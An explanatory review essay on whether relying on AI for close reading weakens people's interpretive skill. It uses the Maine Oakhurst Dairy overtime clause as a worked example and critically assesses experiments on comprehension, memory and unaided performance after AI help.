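# Relying on AI for close reading and the loss of interpretive skill

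## What close reading is and how it is delegated to AI

Close reading means reading a text's own words carefully to work out what it says, how it says it and what a reader can conclude from it. Literature students learn it on poems and novels. Lawyers need it for statutes and judgments, and scholars need it for documents and one another's papers. Interpretive skill is the lasting ability to read a new text closely without help.

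Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do a good deal of this work. A student can ask for the theme of a novel, or a lawyer for the main point of a case, and get a fluent answer in seconds without opening the original text. Delegation means letting an AI system do some or all of the reading. The worry is that people who delegate will lose their interpretive skill, or never gain it.

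In *Reader Bot*, the linguist Naomi Baron (2026) asks what happens to people's reading skills and motivation once AI can read for them. In a podcast later that year, *Negotiating How Much AI Reads for Us*, she said that experiments and self-reports indicate "diminished cognitive effort and potential deskilling". "Potential" is an important qualifier because researchers can observe reduced effort on one text, but lost skill is a prediction about later ones. The University of Chicago Graham School's *Reading in the Age of AI*, an account of the book's launch, reports Baron's view that people who let AI do the reading they once did to relax or to analyse will want to read less, and that their analytical skills will weaken. Baron also fears a loss of pleasure, which is separate from a loss of skill. Publishers Weekly's review, *Reader Bot*, highlights the remark that an AI summary of *Beloved*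 can feel like working through a company's earnings report.

### One clause of Maine law

Maine employers must pay time and a half after 40 hours a week. The law once exempted "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" produce, meat, fish and perishable foods. Oakhurst Dairy's drivers delivered such foods but said they did not pack them. Whether the dairy owed them overtime depended on how the exemption was read.

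A natural one-line summary would be that the law exempts people who process, store, pack or distribute food. That summary has already decided the case for the dairy. It treats "distribution" as an activity of its own, when the words could also mean packing, whether for shipment or for distribution. The federal appeals judges who wrote the First Circuit's *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) went through the clause and found evidence on both sides:

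- No comma stands before "or distribution". A comma there would have settled the matter for the dairy. But Maine's drafting manual tells drafters to omit the comma before the last item of a list, so its absence proves little. (The same manual also urges care when an item in the list is modified, as "packing" is here.)
- Every activity that is certainly exempt ends in "-ing". "Shipment" and "distribution" do not, which suggests that the two belong together, after "packing for".
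- Lists normally have an "or" or "and" before the last item. If the last item is "packing", this list has none. The judges thought this the dairy's best textual point.
- The dairy argued that "shipment" and "distribution" are synonyms, so that packing for both would be redundant. The drivers answered that shipment uses an outside carrier and distribution a seller's own trucks. The dairy's own organization chart seemed to separate them too.

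"The text has, to be candid, not gotten us very far," the judges wrote. The legislative history did not settle the meaning either. The judges adopted the drivers' reading because Maine has a rule that courts must read unclear wage laws liberally, to serve their purpose of protecting workers.

Short accounts omit most of this. Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy’s $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) reported that the dairy later agreed to pay 127 drivers $5 million, but its headline attributes the settlement to grammar rules, which the judges had found inconclusive. Weaver (2017), in *First Circuit Cites Volume 126 Note on State Legislative Drafting*, gives the correct ground for the decision. Weaver was writing for the Yale Law Journal because the court had cited its article on drafting manuals, so the account focuses on the manual and omits both the "-ing" words and the missing "or".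 The court resolved the ambiguity with a rule that applies to laws that protect workers, so the opinion gives no assurance that a missing comma would decide a dispute over a commercial contract, as a lawyer who knows only "the comma case" might expect.

The exemption in the Maine Legislature's *Minimum wage; overtime rate* has also changed. It now uses semicolons throughout and ends "packing for shipment; or distributing of". This wording fixes both the punctuation and the "-ing" problem, so the drivers would almost certainly lose under it.

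### What the practice looks like in class, in court and in research

Literary scholars teach close reading but have had trouble defining it. Leonardo's *Close Reading for the Twenty-First Century* (2026) reviews a book by Dan Sinykin and Johanna Winant that divides the practice into five steps. The reader says what seems to matter in the text, notices a surprising detail, explains how that detail works in its immediate context, argues for how it changes our understanding of the whole text, and connects the result to a larger question. Readers go back and forth between these steps. *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (Zhi, Long and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a poem or novel supports many reasonable readings.

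Critics disagree about how much of close reading is performance. Sinykin (2025), in *The Invention of Close Reading*, reviews the critic John Guillory, who describes close reading as simply "showing the work of reading". Sinykin objects that a good close reader presents a crafted argument, with quotations as evidence, rather than a transcript of their thoughts. If Sinykin is right, AI matters to teachers because a chatbot can produce the argument and the quotations while the student does none of the noticing. A finished essay is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be that its writer can read closely.

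Poor reading predates AI, and close reading developed as a remedy for it. In the 1920s the Cambridge critic I.A. Richards gave students poems without the poets' names and asked for their comments. According to Sinykin, otherwise talented students often failed at basic comprehension. Defector's *Close Reading Is for Everyone* reports that they missed the plain sense, brought in irrelevant memories and fell back on stock responses.

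Close reading of a judgment means separating what the judges decided from what they only recited. The *Oakhurst* opinion sets out the dairy's arguments at length, and a careless reader could quote one of them as the court's view. The opinion also has a footnote praising commas, which is not part of the decision. The judges reversed a ruling for the dairy and sent the case back, but did not award the drivers any money. Because they were a federal court predicting how Maine's highest court would rule, Maine's own courts remain free to disagree.

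A close reader of a research paper asks who took part, what the researchers measured and whether the conclusion follows. Abstracts leave much of this out. Zhi and colleagues report in their abstract that seeing one AI interpretation improved people's performance at reading poems, but they mention only in the body of the paper that 54.8% of that group said they had not used the interpretation.

### Degrees of delegation

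People can hand over very different amounts of this work. In rising order of how much the AI system replaces:

1. Glossing a word. A reader of the *Oakhurst* opinion asks what "asyndeton" means (a list without conjunctions) and carries on reading.
2. Explaining a passage. The system works out a hard sentence or paragraph. The reader still had to notice that it was hard, and still has to fit it into the whole.
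3. Summarising. The system selects what matters, so the reader sees only the details that survived the selection.
4. Interpreting. The system supplies the meaning and the argument for it. Some poetry websites already print an AI interpretation under the poem.
5. Answering questions. Someone asks whether Maine delivery drivers get overtime, receives an answer and never opens the statute. A reader who works this way cannot stumble on anything they did not think to ask about.

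Schools have begun writing rules along similar lines. A teacher sent the literacy researcher Timothy Shanahan one school's scale for AI use, which lets students simplify or translate texts with AI at level 1, use AI explanations at level 3 and have AI summarise several sources at level 4. In *AI and Reading Comprehension*, Shanahan (2026) objects to the summaries and also doubts that level 1 is as harmless as it looks. As a test, Shanahan had ChatGPT simplify a page of *Little House on the Prairie*. In the original, the family leaves the house "lonely and empty in the clearing among the big trees". ChatGPT replaced this with "They drove away and never came back." From the new sentence, a pupil can't tell what the family left behind or where it stood, or consider what "lonely and empty" suggests about it.

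Shanahan compares the practice to hiring someone to do your exercise. On this view, better AI would not help, because even a perfectly accurate simplification removes the difficulty that pupils need to practise on. Baron accepts simplified texts for younger readers and non-native speakers, as long as they still engage with the original. Both positions are about learners. A practised reader in a hurry may lose only the details that a simplified text omits, so the list above is not ordered by harm. Thomas (2026), in *How To Use AI for the Ancient Art of Close Reading*, goes further and presents language models as an aid to close reading itself.

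### Earlier aids, and what AI changes

Readers had help long before AI. Authors put abstracts at the top of their papers, and legal publishers print headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a case, above the judgment. Students have had CliffsNotes for decades and SparkNotes more recently. A reader commenting on Watkins's *No One is Talking About AI's Impact on Reading* also mentioned glossaries, indexes, commentaries and book reviews, and pointed out that nobody expects a person to get through *Finnegans Wake* alone. Some older aids have also been used to develop AI tools. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, report on a copyright appeal involving Ross Intelligence, which used headnotes by the attorney-editors of the Westlaw database to develop an AI research tool.

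AI is partly a quicker CliffsNotes, but it can do much more. Study guides cover well-known books, while *The Importance of Reading in the Age of AI* (George Washington University, 2026) points out that a language model can produce a detailed, personalised essay on nearly any assigned text in seconds. Readers used to have a reason to go back to the source when a study guide didn't cover a point, but now they can ask the model a follow-up question instead. An AI summary may also have only one reader, whereas thousands of lawyers see the same headnote and one of them is likely to catch a mistake in it.

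The writing teacher Marc Watkins tried two AI reading assistants, ExplainPaper and SciSpace, in first-year courses. Students loved them. Watkins worried that the tools did more to help students finish the task quickly than to help them learn to read, but granted that they could greatly help neurodiverse students and second-language readers. Some students saw a problem only when Watkins asked how they would feel if a teacher used such a tool on their essays.

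### Four outcomes that people confuse

Arguments about AI and reading often go wrong because the two sides are measuring different outcomes. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a second-year medical resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" but who struggled to explain its reasoning when asked. The quality of the note and the resident's understanding of it are separate outcomes. Two others concern what happens after the AI is gone.

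| Outcome | What researchers test | Study that can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work done with AI | The essay, memo or answer, with AI available | Randomised experiment comparing people with and without AI |
| Understanding of the text at hand | Questions about that text, with the AI and its output removed | Randomised experiment with a test afterwards, ideally repeated after a delay |
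| Unaided performance on a new text | A fresh text, with no AI for anyone | Randomised experiment with a practice period, then the same unaided test for both groups |
| Skill over years | Unaided tests, repeated over time | Study that follows the same people for years, or compares groups who trained with and without AI |

A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance. This evens out differences between the groups on average, so researchers can attribute a later gap to the condition. If researchers instead compare students who already use AI with students who don't, any gap may exist because weaker readers chose to use AI. Researchers are unlikely to randomise lawyers to ten years with or without AI, so evidence on long-term skill will be weaker than evidence on a single afternoon's reading.

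To compare results across tests with different scales, researchers report an effect size. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores:

*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If readers without AI average 70 points on a test, readers with AI average 65, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average reader in the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group. The same people can show a *d* of 0.5 in favour of AI on essays they write with it and a *d* of 0.5 against AI on a test they take without it.

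Three terms describe how delegation might lead to lost skill. Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task requires. Most cognitive offloading is harmless. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which the person would have learned it. One test score is not enough to distinguish deskilling from never-skilling. A lawyer who misreads a statute may have lost the skill or may never have learned it. Finding out which would require earlier scores or a comparison with lawyers who trained without AI.

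### The chain from one reader to a community

The larger fear, which Watkins voices when he imagines the effects spreading through society for generations, needs several things to be true in turn:

1. People who delegate take less from a text than people who read the source.
2. People who delegate habitually do worse on new texts when they have no AI.
3. They also stop checking the AI's reading against the source, a case of automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.
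4. In professions, AI takes over the reading on which newcomers used to learn, so that juniors never acquire the skill while seniors lose practice or retire.
5. The community is left with too few people who can recognise a wrong reading, and mistakes stand.

Any of these claims could be true without the next one being true. The second is false if people mostly delegate reading they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a lawyer who has AI summarise forty cases and then reads the best five closely may be getting as much practice as before. The fifth is more plausible if Guillory is right that people learn close reading by "demonstration and imitation", since learners then need skilled readers to copy. Other causes also affect the same readers. In a survey by Baron and Anne Mangen, 49% of US university faculty said they assigned less reading than in the past, with 34% citing students ignoring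 the assignments as the reason. Students who read less would lose practice even if they never used a chatbot.

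## What readers understand and remember when AI summarises or interprets the text

The simplest way to test whether people understand and remember less from an AI summary than from the source is to give some people the source and others the summary, take both away, and ask questions about the source. Researchers have seldom done exactly this. More often they have let everyone read the source and given some of them a chatbot as well, or compared an AI answer with a web search. The results vary a lot with the comparison used.

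### When a summary replaces the source

Etkin, Etkin and colleagues (2025), in *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages*, made the direct comparison as one part of a larger experiment. They recruited 228 Americans aged 18 to 22 online and kept 195 for analysis, after removing people who scored below chance or took unusual amounts of time. Each person worked through five passages from the ACT, a US college admissions test, under five conditions in random order:

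- the passage with no AI
- a summary written by GPT-4, in place of the passage
- the passage sorted under AI-written headings that readers could expand or collapse
- the passage plus a tutor chatbot that answered questions
- the passage plus a "Socratic" chatbot that discussed the passage with the reader by asking questions

Ten multiple-choice questions followed each passage, with the text and the AI both gone. (If a question referred to particular lines, those lines appeared.)

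The paper's main conclusion is that AI helps weaker readers and harms stronger ones. The researchers split participants at the median score on the passage they read without AI. The lower group's average was 44.9% without AI and 55.4% with the summary, while the upper group's fell from 82.5% to 66.5%.

This split is unreliable because a ten-question test is noisy, and some people fall into the lower or upper group through bad or good luck with the passage. Both groups would drift back towards their usual scores on the next passage even if the AI had no effect. This is regression to the mean, and it produces the same pattern that the paper reports. Two checks avoid this problem.

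Across all participants, the published means weighted by group size average about 69% with no AI and 62% with the summary. Etkin and colleagues also split participants by a separate measure, their earlier SAT or ACT scores. On this split, scores with the summary were lower in every group: 67.6% against 76.5% for high scorers, 61.5% against 66.2% for low scorers, and 56.8% against 62.1% for people who had taken neither test. Only the high scorers' drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 tries).

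Reading the summary seems to have lowered scores by six or seven percentage points on average, and little evidence remains that it helps weaker readers. Even the low scorers had better admissions scores than the national average, so we can't learn much from the experiment about people who really struggle to read.

Some of the lost points were probably on questions about details that the summary left out. Missing those details is a drawback of reading a summary, but it is different from taking in the same information less deeply. To tell the two apart, researchers have to hold the information constant.

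*Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the basic version, in which the researchers asked 1,104 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. The participants researched the topic with either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice. To hold the facts constant, another version had 1,979 people type a single query and gave them the same results either as linked websites or as one ChatGPT-style summary. A third version kept everyone on Google and compared ordinary search results with Google's AI Overview when people researched advice on living more healthily.

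People who used the summaries spent less time learning, and said they had learned fewer new things and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was also shorter and more alike. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, found the AI-based advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

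Adding links to the summary did not solve the problem. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, an article in Science News Explores, describes an experiment with about 800 people. Only about one in four of those who got ChatGPT answers with web links clicked on any of them.

The same-facts version is good evidence that format matters as well as content. But the outcomes here are people's own reports of what they learned and the advice they wrote, neither of which directly tests memory. Someone can know a lot about tomatoes and still write only two lines to an imaginary friend, especially when, as Hedrih points out, the pay does not depend on the quality of the advice. The task also differs somewhat from close reading, because web pages about gardening are interchangeable in a way that statutes and poems are not.

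However, AI summaries of historical events raised readers' factual recall in research whose first study had 193 participants. Plain-language summaries that AI tailors to individual readers have also had favourable results.

These findings need not conflict with the ACT result. A summary leaves out details and makes the remaining facts easier to find and remember, so scores depend heavily on which questions are on the test. The ACT questions were written for the full passage. People who read a summary will do better on a test of the main facts, and better recall of those facts is useful to someone who needs nothing more. It would not have helped with the Maine overtime case, which depended on the exact wording.

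### When the reader has both the source and the AI

Many students use a chatbot alongside a text rather than in place of it. *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this. The researchers recruited 405 pupils aged 14 to 15 at seven English schools and analysed 344 of them. Most of the others were excluded because they missed or did not finish the second session, or knew much more about one topic than the other. Each pupil studied two history passages of about 385 words, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis, spending 10 to 15 minutes on each.

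All the pupils used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo for one passage. For the other, 184 took notes without AI and 160 took notes with the chatbot available. Nobody told them a test was coming. Three days later they answered questions on literal retention (facts stated in the passage) and comprehension (connecting or inferring things), and a free recall question that asked for everything they could remember.

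| Test (maximum score) | 184 pupils: AI alone | Same pupils: notes | 160 pupils: AI alone | Same pupils: AI and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal retention (20) | 8.83 | 10.80 | 8.95 | 9.68 |
| Comprehension (12) | 4.00 | 4.89 | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Free recall (50) | 4.32 | 5.36 | 4.32 | 4.20 |

Pupils scored higher on all three measures when they took notes than when they used the chatbot, with effect sizes of 0.44 for literal retention, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall. Kreijkes and colleagues calculated these by dividing by the spread of each pupil's difference between the two passages, not by the spread of scores. On that basis, 0.44 means that roughly two pupils in three retained more of the passage they took notes on. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot helped much less (0.13 and 0.14, both only just statistically significant) and did not improve free recall.

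The experiment had no group that simply read the passage, so it doesn't show whether using the chatbot helped comprehension, harmed it or made no difference. The researchers found that note-taking was better than talking to a chatbot, which is as much evidence for note-taking as against AI. They left out a reading-only group partly because they expected almost any activity to work better than passive reading. If they were right, the chatbot probably helped pupils' comprehension.

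The pupils' impressions did not match their scores. In the group that tried the chatbot and notes separately, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes. The group also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text, and said it took less effort. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, likewise writes that getting a polished answer and moving on "feels like effortless learning". Yet the adults in the gardening experiments reported learning less from AI summaries, so people don't always overrate AI. Teachers should probably not rely on self-reports when deciding whether a tool works.

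Etkin and colleagues included a plain-reading condition, so their three other tools can be compared with reading the passage alone. Averaged over all 195 people, scores were about 69% for the passage alone, 68% with the outline, 68% with the tutor chatbot and 71% with the Socratic chatbot. Having AI next to the text therefore did little harm on average, and the Socratic chatbot may have helped a bit.

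The Socratic chatbot helped weaker readers. People with low admissions scores improved from 66.2% to 71.7% (*p* = 0.03), and people who had taken neither test improved from 62.1% to 70.2% (*p* = 0.017). High scorers fell from 76.5% to 72.1%, but that drop could easily be chance. The evidence for the gains is fairly weak, because the researchers compared four tools in three groups, and one or two of those twelve comparisons are likely to look significant by chance. The gains are still plausible, because the Socratic chatbot required people to engage with it, whereas they could ignore the tutor completely.

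Both experiments took place in 2024 with models that are well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but mistakes do not seem to have driven these results. Etkin and colleagues reviewed the AI's responses afterwards and found nothing that looked made up. Errors do matter a good deal in summaries of research papers, however. A better model might explain a passage more clearly but also leave the reader with even less to do.

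### Interpreting a poem with an AI interpretation on the page

The most favourable result for AI comes from the experiment closest to literary close reading. Zhi and colleagues asked 400 American adults to interpret three poems: Linda Pastan's "Love Poem", Marilyn Nelson's "Dusting" and Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". Participants first read each poem alone, then had to pick out a distinctive word or phrase, a line that revealed the poet's perspective and an element of style, and explain in two or three sentences what each contributed to the poem.

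In three randomly assigned groups, 141 people did this unaided, 115 had one GPT-4o interpretation below the poem, and 144 had three, with one visible and two a click away. Trained graders scored the explanations from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and participants rated their own experience from 1 to 7. The right-hand column gives the graders' scores for the AI's own answers.

| Average score | No AI | One AI interpretation | Three AI interpretations | The AI's own answers |
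|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of interpretation (1–5) | 1.65 | 2.52 | 2.25 | 4.00 |
| Quality of writing (1–5) | 1.68 | 2.71 | 2.46 | 4.07 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.4 | – |
| Appreciation of the poem (1–7) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | – |
| Confidence in interpreting it (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.3 | – |

Giving people one AI interpretation raised the quality of their answers by about one standard deviation, a very large effect for this kind of research. It also raised all three measures of pleasure. Giving people three interpretations improved the answers less and did not improve pleasure. Some people found the extra interpretations discouraging. One wrote that the AI understood the text better than they did and that "I just couldn't compete".

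Readers' experience with the humanities affected how much they enjoyed the poems but hardly affected how well they interpreted them. Zhi and colleagues counted readers as experienced if they had taken at least one college humanities course, as 51.6% of the sample had. Both groups wrote better interpretations with AI. Only the inexperienced readers enjoyed the poems more when given one AI interpretation, and being given three made the experienced readers less confident. However, one course is not much experience, and the experienced readers were only slightly better at spotting a poem's features and no better at explaining them, so these results shouldn't be taken as evidence about literature students, let alone critics.

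It is hard to tell what the scores measure, because the AI had already answered the same questions the participants were answering, and its answers stayed on the screen while they wrote. In about 15% of cases, participants submitted the AI's text as their own, usually by copying and pasting. These answers scored 3.56 for interpretation, but that score reflects GPT-4o's ability to interpret a poem rather than the participant's.

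Copying can't explain all of the gain, though. Without the fully copied answers, people given one AI interpretation still averaged about 2.3, against 1.65 for people given none. People said they had not used the AI in over half of the poem readings with one interpretation and in 47.0% of those with three. Those who had one interpretation and said they ignored it still averaged 2.19, and they enjoyed the poems more than anyone else did.

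Zhi and colleagues suggest that these people learned from the AI without realising it, by seeing what a good answer looks like. That may well be right, since few people know what a critic means by "explain the effect of this line", and an example helps. But dividing people by what they chose to do loses the benefit of random assignment. People who turn down help with a poem may just like poems. Those who copied everything gave the lowest enjoyment ratings, but they may have copied because they were already bored.

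Readers given AI interpretations may also have paid less attention to the poem itself. They kept their cursor over the poem for 9.9% of the time with one interpretation and 9.6% with three, compared with 13.5% for people working unaided. This is only suggestive, because a cursor is a poor guide to where someone is looking.

### Why doing the work might help memory

Kreijkes and colleagues explain the advantage of notes with older research on reading and memory. On this account, a reader understands a text at several levels: the words and grammar, the ideas that the text states, and a mental picture of the situation, which includes what the text only implies. In the Maine clause, the words are the list of activities, and the stated idea is that those activities are exempt from overtime. The reader has to infer whether someone who only drives the truck is exempt. Readers make inferences by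 connecting one part of the text to another or to something they already know. Each connection later serves as a cue for recalling the rest, so the more people think about something they read, the better they remember it.

Taking notes makes a reader do three things that an AI summary does for them:

1. **Selecting.** Nobody can write everything down, so the reader has to decide what matters.
2. **Connecting.** Ideas from different paragraphs end up next to each other, and the reader has to work out how they relate.
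3. **Restating.** Putting a point in new words is difficult without understanding it.

If working through a text is what builds memory of it, readers who do so should remember more than readers who are given the resulting summary or interpretation, even when the facts are the same. Copied notes should do little to help readers remember. AI that prompts readers to interpret the text themselves should do less harm than AI that interprets it for them.

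Pupils who had both the chatbot and a notepad wrote about as many words as pupils who only took notes, roughly 100, but gained less from their notes. About a quarter of them had copied heavily from the chatbot, with more than 70% of their three-word sequences matching its output, and 16% had copied nearly everything. In the gardening experiment, the advice was thinner even though the facts were the same. In the ACT experiment, readers did worst with the replacement summary and best with the Socratic chatbot.

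Other results fit less well:

- Most pupils did not use the chatbot to avoid summarising. They sent 4,929 prompts, of which 588 asked for a summary and 1,479 asked for elaboration or deeper understanding. One pupil wanted to know why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela. This is what a curious reader does, but the test covered only the passage. Pupils taking notes may have done better partly because they spent their time on material that was in the test, a possibility that Kreijkes and colleagues raise themselves.
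- Simple measures of effort do not predict the scores. Pupils spent about a minute longer on notes than on the chatbot, but time on task did not predict how well they did. In the ACT experiment, people who typed more to the chatbots gained no more from them, although people who spent longer with the Socratic one did gain slightly more.
- In a study of AI-written margin notes, more human involvement did not raise comprehension. If doing the work is what counts, it should have.

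A defender of the theory could reasonably answer that adjusting or approving an AI's note is a different kind of involvement from writing one. But that answer makes the theory harder to test unless its supporters specify in advance which kinds count. The theory seems strongest when applied to copying and to summaries that replace the text. The claim that any extra effort improves understanding seems doubtful.

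The poem results neither support nor undermine the theory about memory, which makes no firm prediction about how well people write with a model answer in front of them. Zhi and colleagues also did not ask anyone to recall a poem afterwards. A better study would give everyone the same passage and vary only whether the reader or the AI writes the summary, with a third group that just reads. A delayed test would show whether writing the summary affects what readers remember.

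### Which comparisons favour the source

Sorting the results by what researchers compared removes most of the apparent conflict between them:

- **Source against AI summary.** The source wins when the questions go with the full text, as with the ACT passages. Separate web pages also beat a summary of the same facts, judged by the advice people wrote. AI summaries do well when the goal is to recall facts, as with the historical events.
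- **Source alone against source plus AI.** The ACT readers did about equally well either way, with some sign of a benefit for weaker readers who had the Socratic chatbot. The poetry readers wrote much better answers with AI, while they still had it.
- **Source plus notes against source plus AI.** Notes win. This shows what pupils give up if a chatbot replaces their notes, which is a narrower point than what they give up by using a chatbot at all.

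The claim that people who delegate reading to AI take less from a text is therefore fairly well supported when the AI's version replaces the source and the details matter, but not when people also read the source. Many readers outside these experiments skip the source, and none of the experiments measured how often this happens.

None of the studies measured interpretive skill either. Every test was about the text people had studied, not a new one, and the longest delay was three days. Pupils who took notes remembered more about apartheid than those who used a chatbot, but the tests don't show whether either method changed how well they would read a new passage. Zhi and colleagues left out a test without the AI because people who read poems online are not mainly trying to learn.

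## How well people read once the AI help is taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether using AI weakens interpretive skill. The researchers gave people reading questions with an AI assistant, then gave them new texts without the assistant.

### Three questions without GPT-5

Liu and colleagues recruited 201 Americans online for a session of about 13 minutes. Everyone first answered one easy question alone. A randomly chosen group then answered five questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, which had access to the texts, the question and the possible answers. The others answered the same five questions with a sidebar of general test-taking tips. Both sidebars then disappeared, and everyone answered three more questions.

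The questions came from practice material for the SAT, a US college admissions test. Each tested close reading on a small scale by giving two short texts that took different positions and asking how the writer of one would respond to the other. In one of the three final questions, an analyst predicts that a new bus lane will slow most commuters down in its first year, while two economists argue that such lanes pay off over several years. The right answer is that the economists would ask the analyst to check whether the delays last. One wrong option has them say that North American cities are fundamentally different. The economists never say this, but a careless reader might pick it because their data come from Europe and Latin America.

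The researchers analysed results from 168 people, after excluding those who failed an attention check or the easy first question. Those who had used GPT-5 solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for those who had worked alone (*d* = −0.42, *p* = 0.007). They also skipped 8% of the questions, while those who had worked alone skipped 1%.

On a three-question test, the gap comes to about 0.4 of a question per person. The AI group failed to solve 24% of the questions, more than double the unaided group's 11%. *d* can't be interpreted here as if the scores followed a bell curve, because three questions allow only four possible scores and at least about two-thirds of the unaided group must have got everything right. The 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.11 to 0.73, so the true effect could be slight or quite large.

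Skipping seems to account for about half of the gap. If skipped questions counted as wrong, as they did in the researchers' experiments on fractions, the AI group got roughly 83% of the questions they attempted right, compared with 90% for the others. The researchers also counted an answer as a skip if it took less than five seconds, which is too fast to have read the texts, so some of the lower scores came from people not reading. A lawyer who has the skill to read a statute closely but doesn't bother will still give bad advice, though not bothering would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

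It is also unclear whether GPT-5 made anyone worse. The unaided group had just worked through five questions of the same type, so they may have improved with practice while the AI group stayed the same. Scores from before the practice would normally settle this, but the only earlier question was the easy one, which everyone in the analysis had got right.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

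Liu and colleagues also ran two experiments on fractions, which show more about who was affected. In the first, people who had practised with GPT-5 solved 57% of the test problems alone, against 74% for people who had practised without it. This gap overstates the effect because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people with GPT-5 could solve three without being able to do fractions. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the unaided group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

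In the second experiment, the researchers screened people on easy problems before the AI appeared, as they later did for reading. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77% (*d* = −0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also appeared in the practice set. People who had worked it out by hand had already done a third of the test, so missed practice probably explains part of the gap here too.

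Afterwards the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant:

| Use of GPT-5 in practice | People | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| None available (control group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Only people who asked the AI for answers seem to have done worse once the help was taken away. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had no AI.

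But people chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't causal, as Liu and colleagues say. In the third row of the table, people who ignored GPT-5 solved 12 percentage points more of the problems than the control group, though they got no more help. Ignoring GPT-5 can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. The people who asked for answers may have been worse or less motivated. The four groups had similar scores on the screening problems, but there were only three and they were easy, so they would have missed many differences in skill.

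To find out whether hints are safer, researchers have to decide who gets them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly 1,000 maths pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on input from teachers and gave pupils hints instead of the answer. The third had only textbooks and notes. Pupils practised for four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

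According to figures quoted in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the third group in practice but 17% worse on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. GPT Tutor removed most of the loss. Bastani and colleagues think pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch".

This is much stronger evidence than the table above that the kind of help matters, although GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in its teacher input as well as its hints. It is weaker evidence that hints teach people anything, because avoiding most of a loss leaves pupils roughly where they would have been with a textbook. The loss was also smaller than "17%" suggests, at about 0.19 standard deviations.

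### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the skipping. One is that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. After GPT-5 has answered five questions in a few seconds each, spending a minute on two paragraphs about bus lanes feels slow. They compare this to getting used to a higher standard of living. They also expect the effect to grow with use, because each question handed to the AI makes the next one feel like more of a chore to do alone.

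The other explanation is that people lose track of what they can understand on their own. Readers find out that they can manage a hard passage by working through it. If they give it to an AI instead, they don't find this out, and may later give up on a passage they could have understood.

The researchers tested neither idea, though they could have asked people how long the questions ought to take or how many they expected to get right. Participants may also have skipped questions simply because they lost nothing by doing so. The researchers had told them that pay did not depend on correct answers and, in the fraction experiments, that wrong answers carried no penalty. After watching a machine do the task, people may have seen little point in doing it themselves. If so, the effect might disappear as soon as the answers mattered.

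### Students who knew more a week later

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a longer and more closely supervised experiment. In computer labs at Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates each had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words. All of them had an introductory text of about 1,300 words. A randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and about two-thirds of that half did.

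Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a longer test with new questions and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without AI.

On the first test, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. After a week they were still 5.1 points ahead of the others, who then averaged 49.5%. Both gaps equal 0.27 standard deviations. The second essays were also somewhat better in style and in relevance to the question, though the gain in overall quality could be due to chance.

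Students in the AI group were more likely to cheat on the test behind the first result, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for up to a third of the gain.

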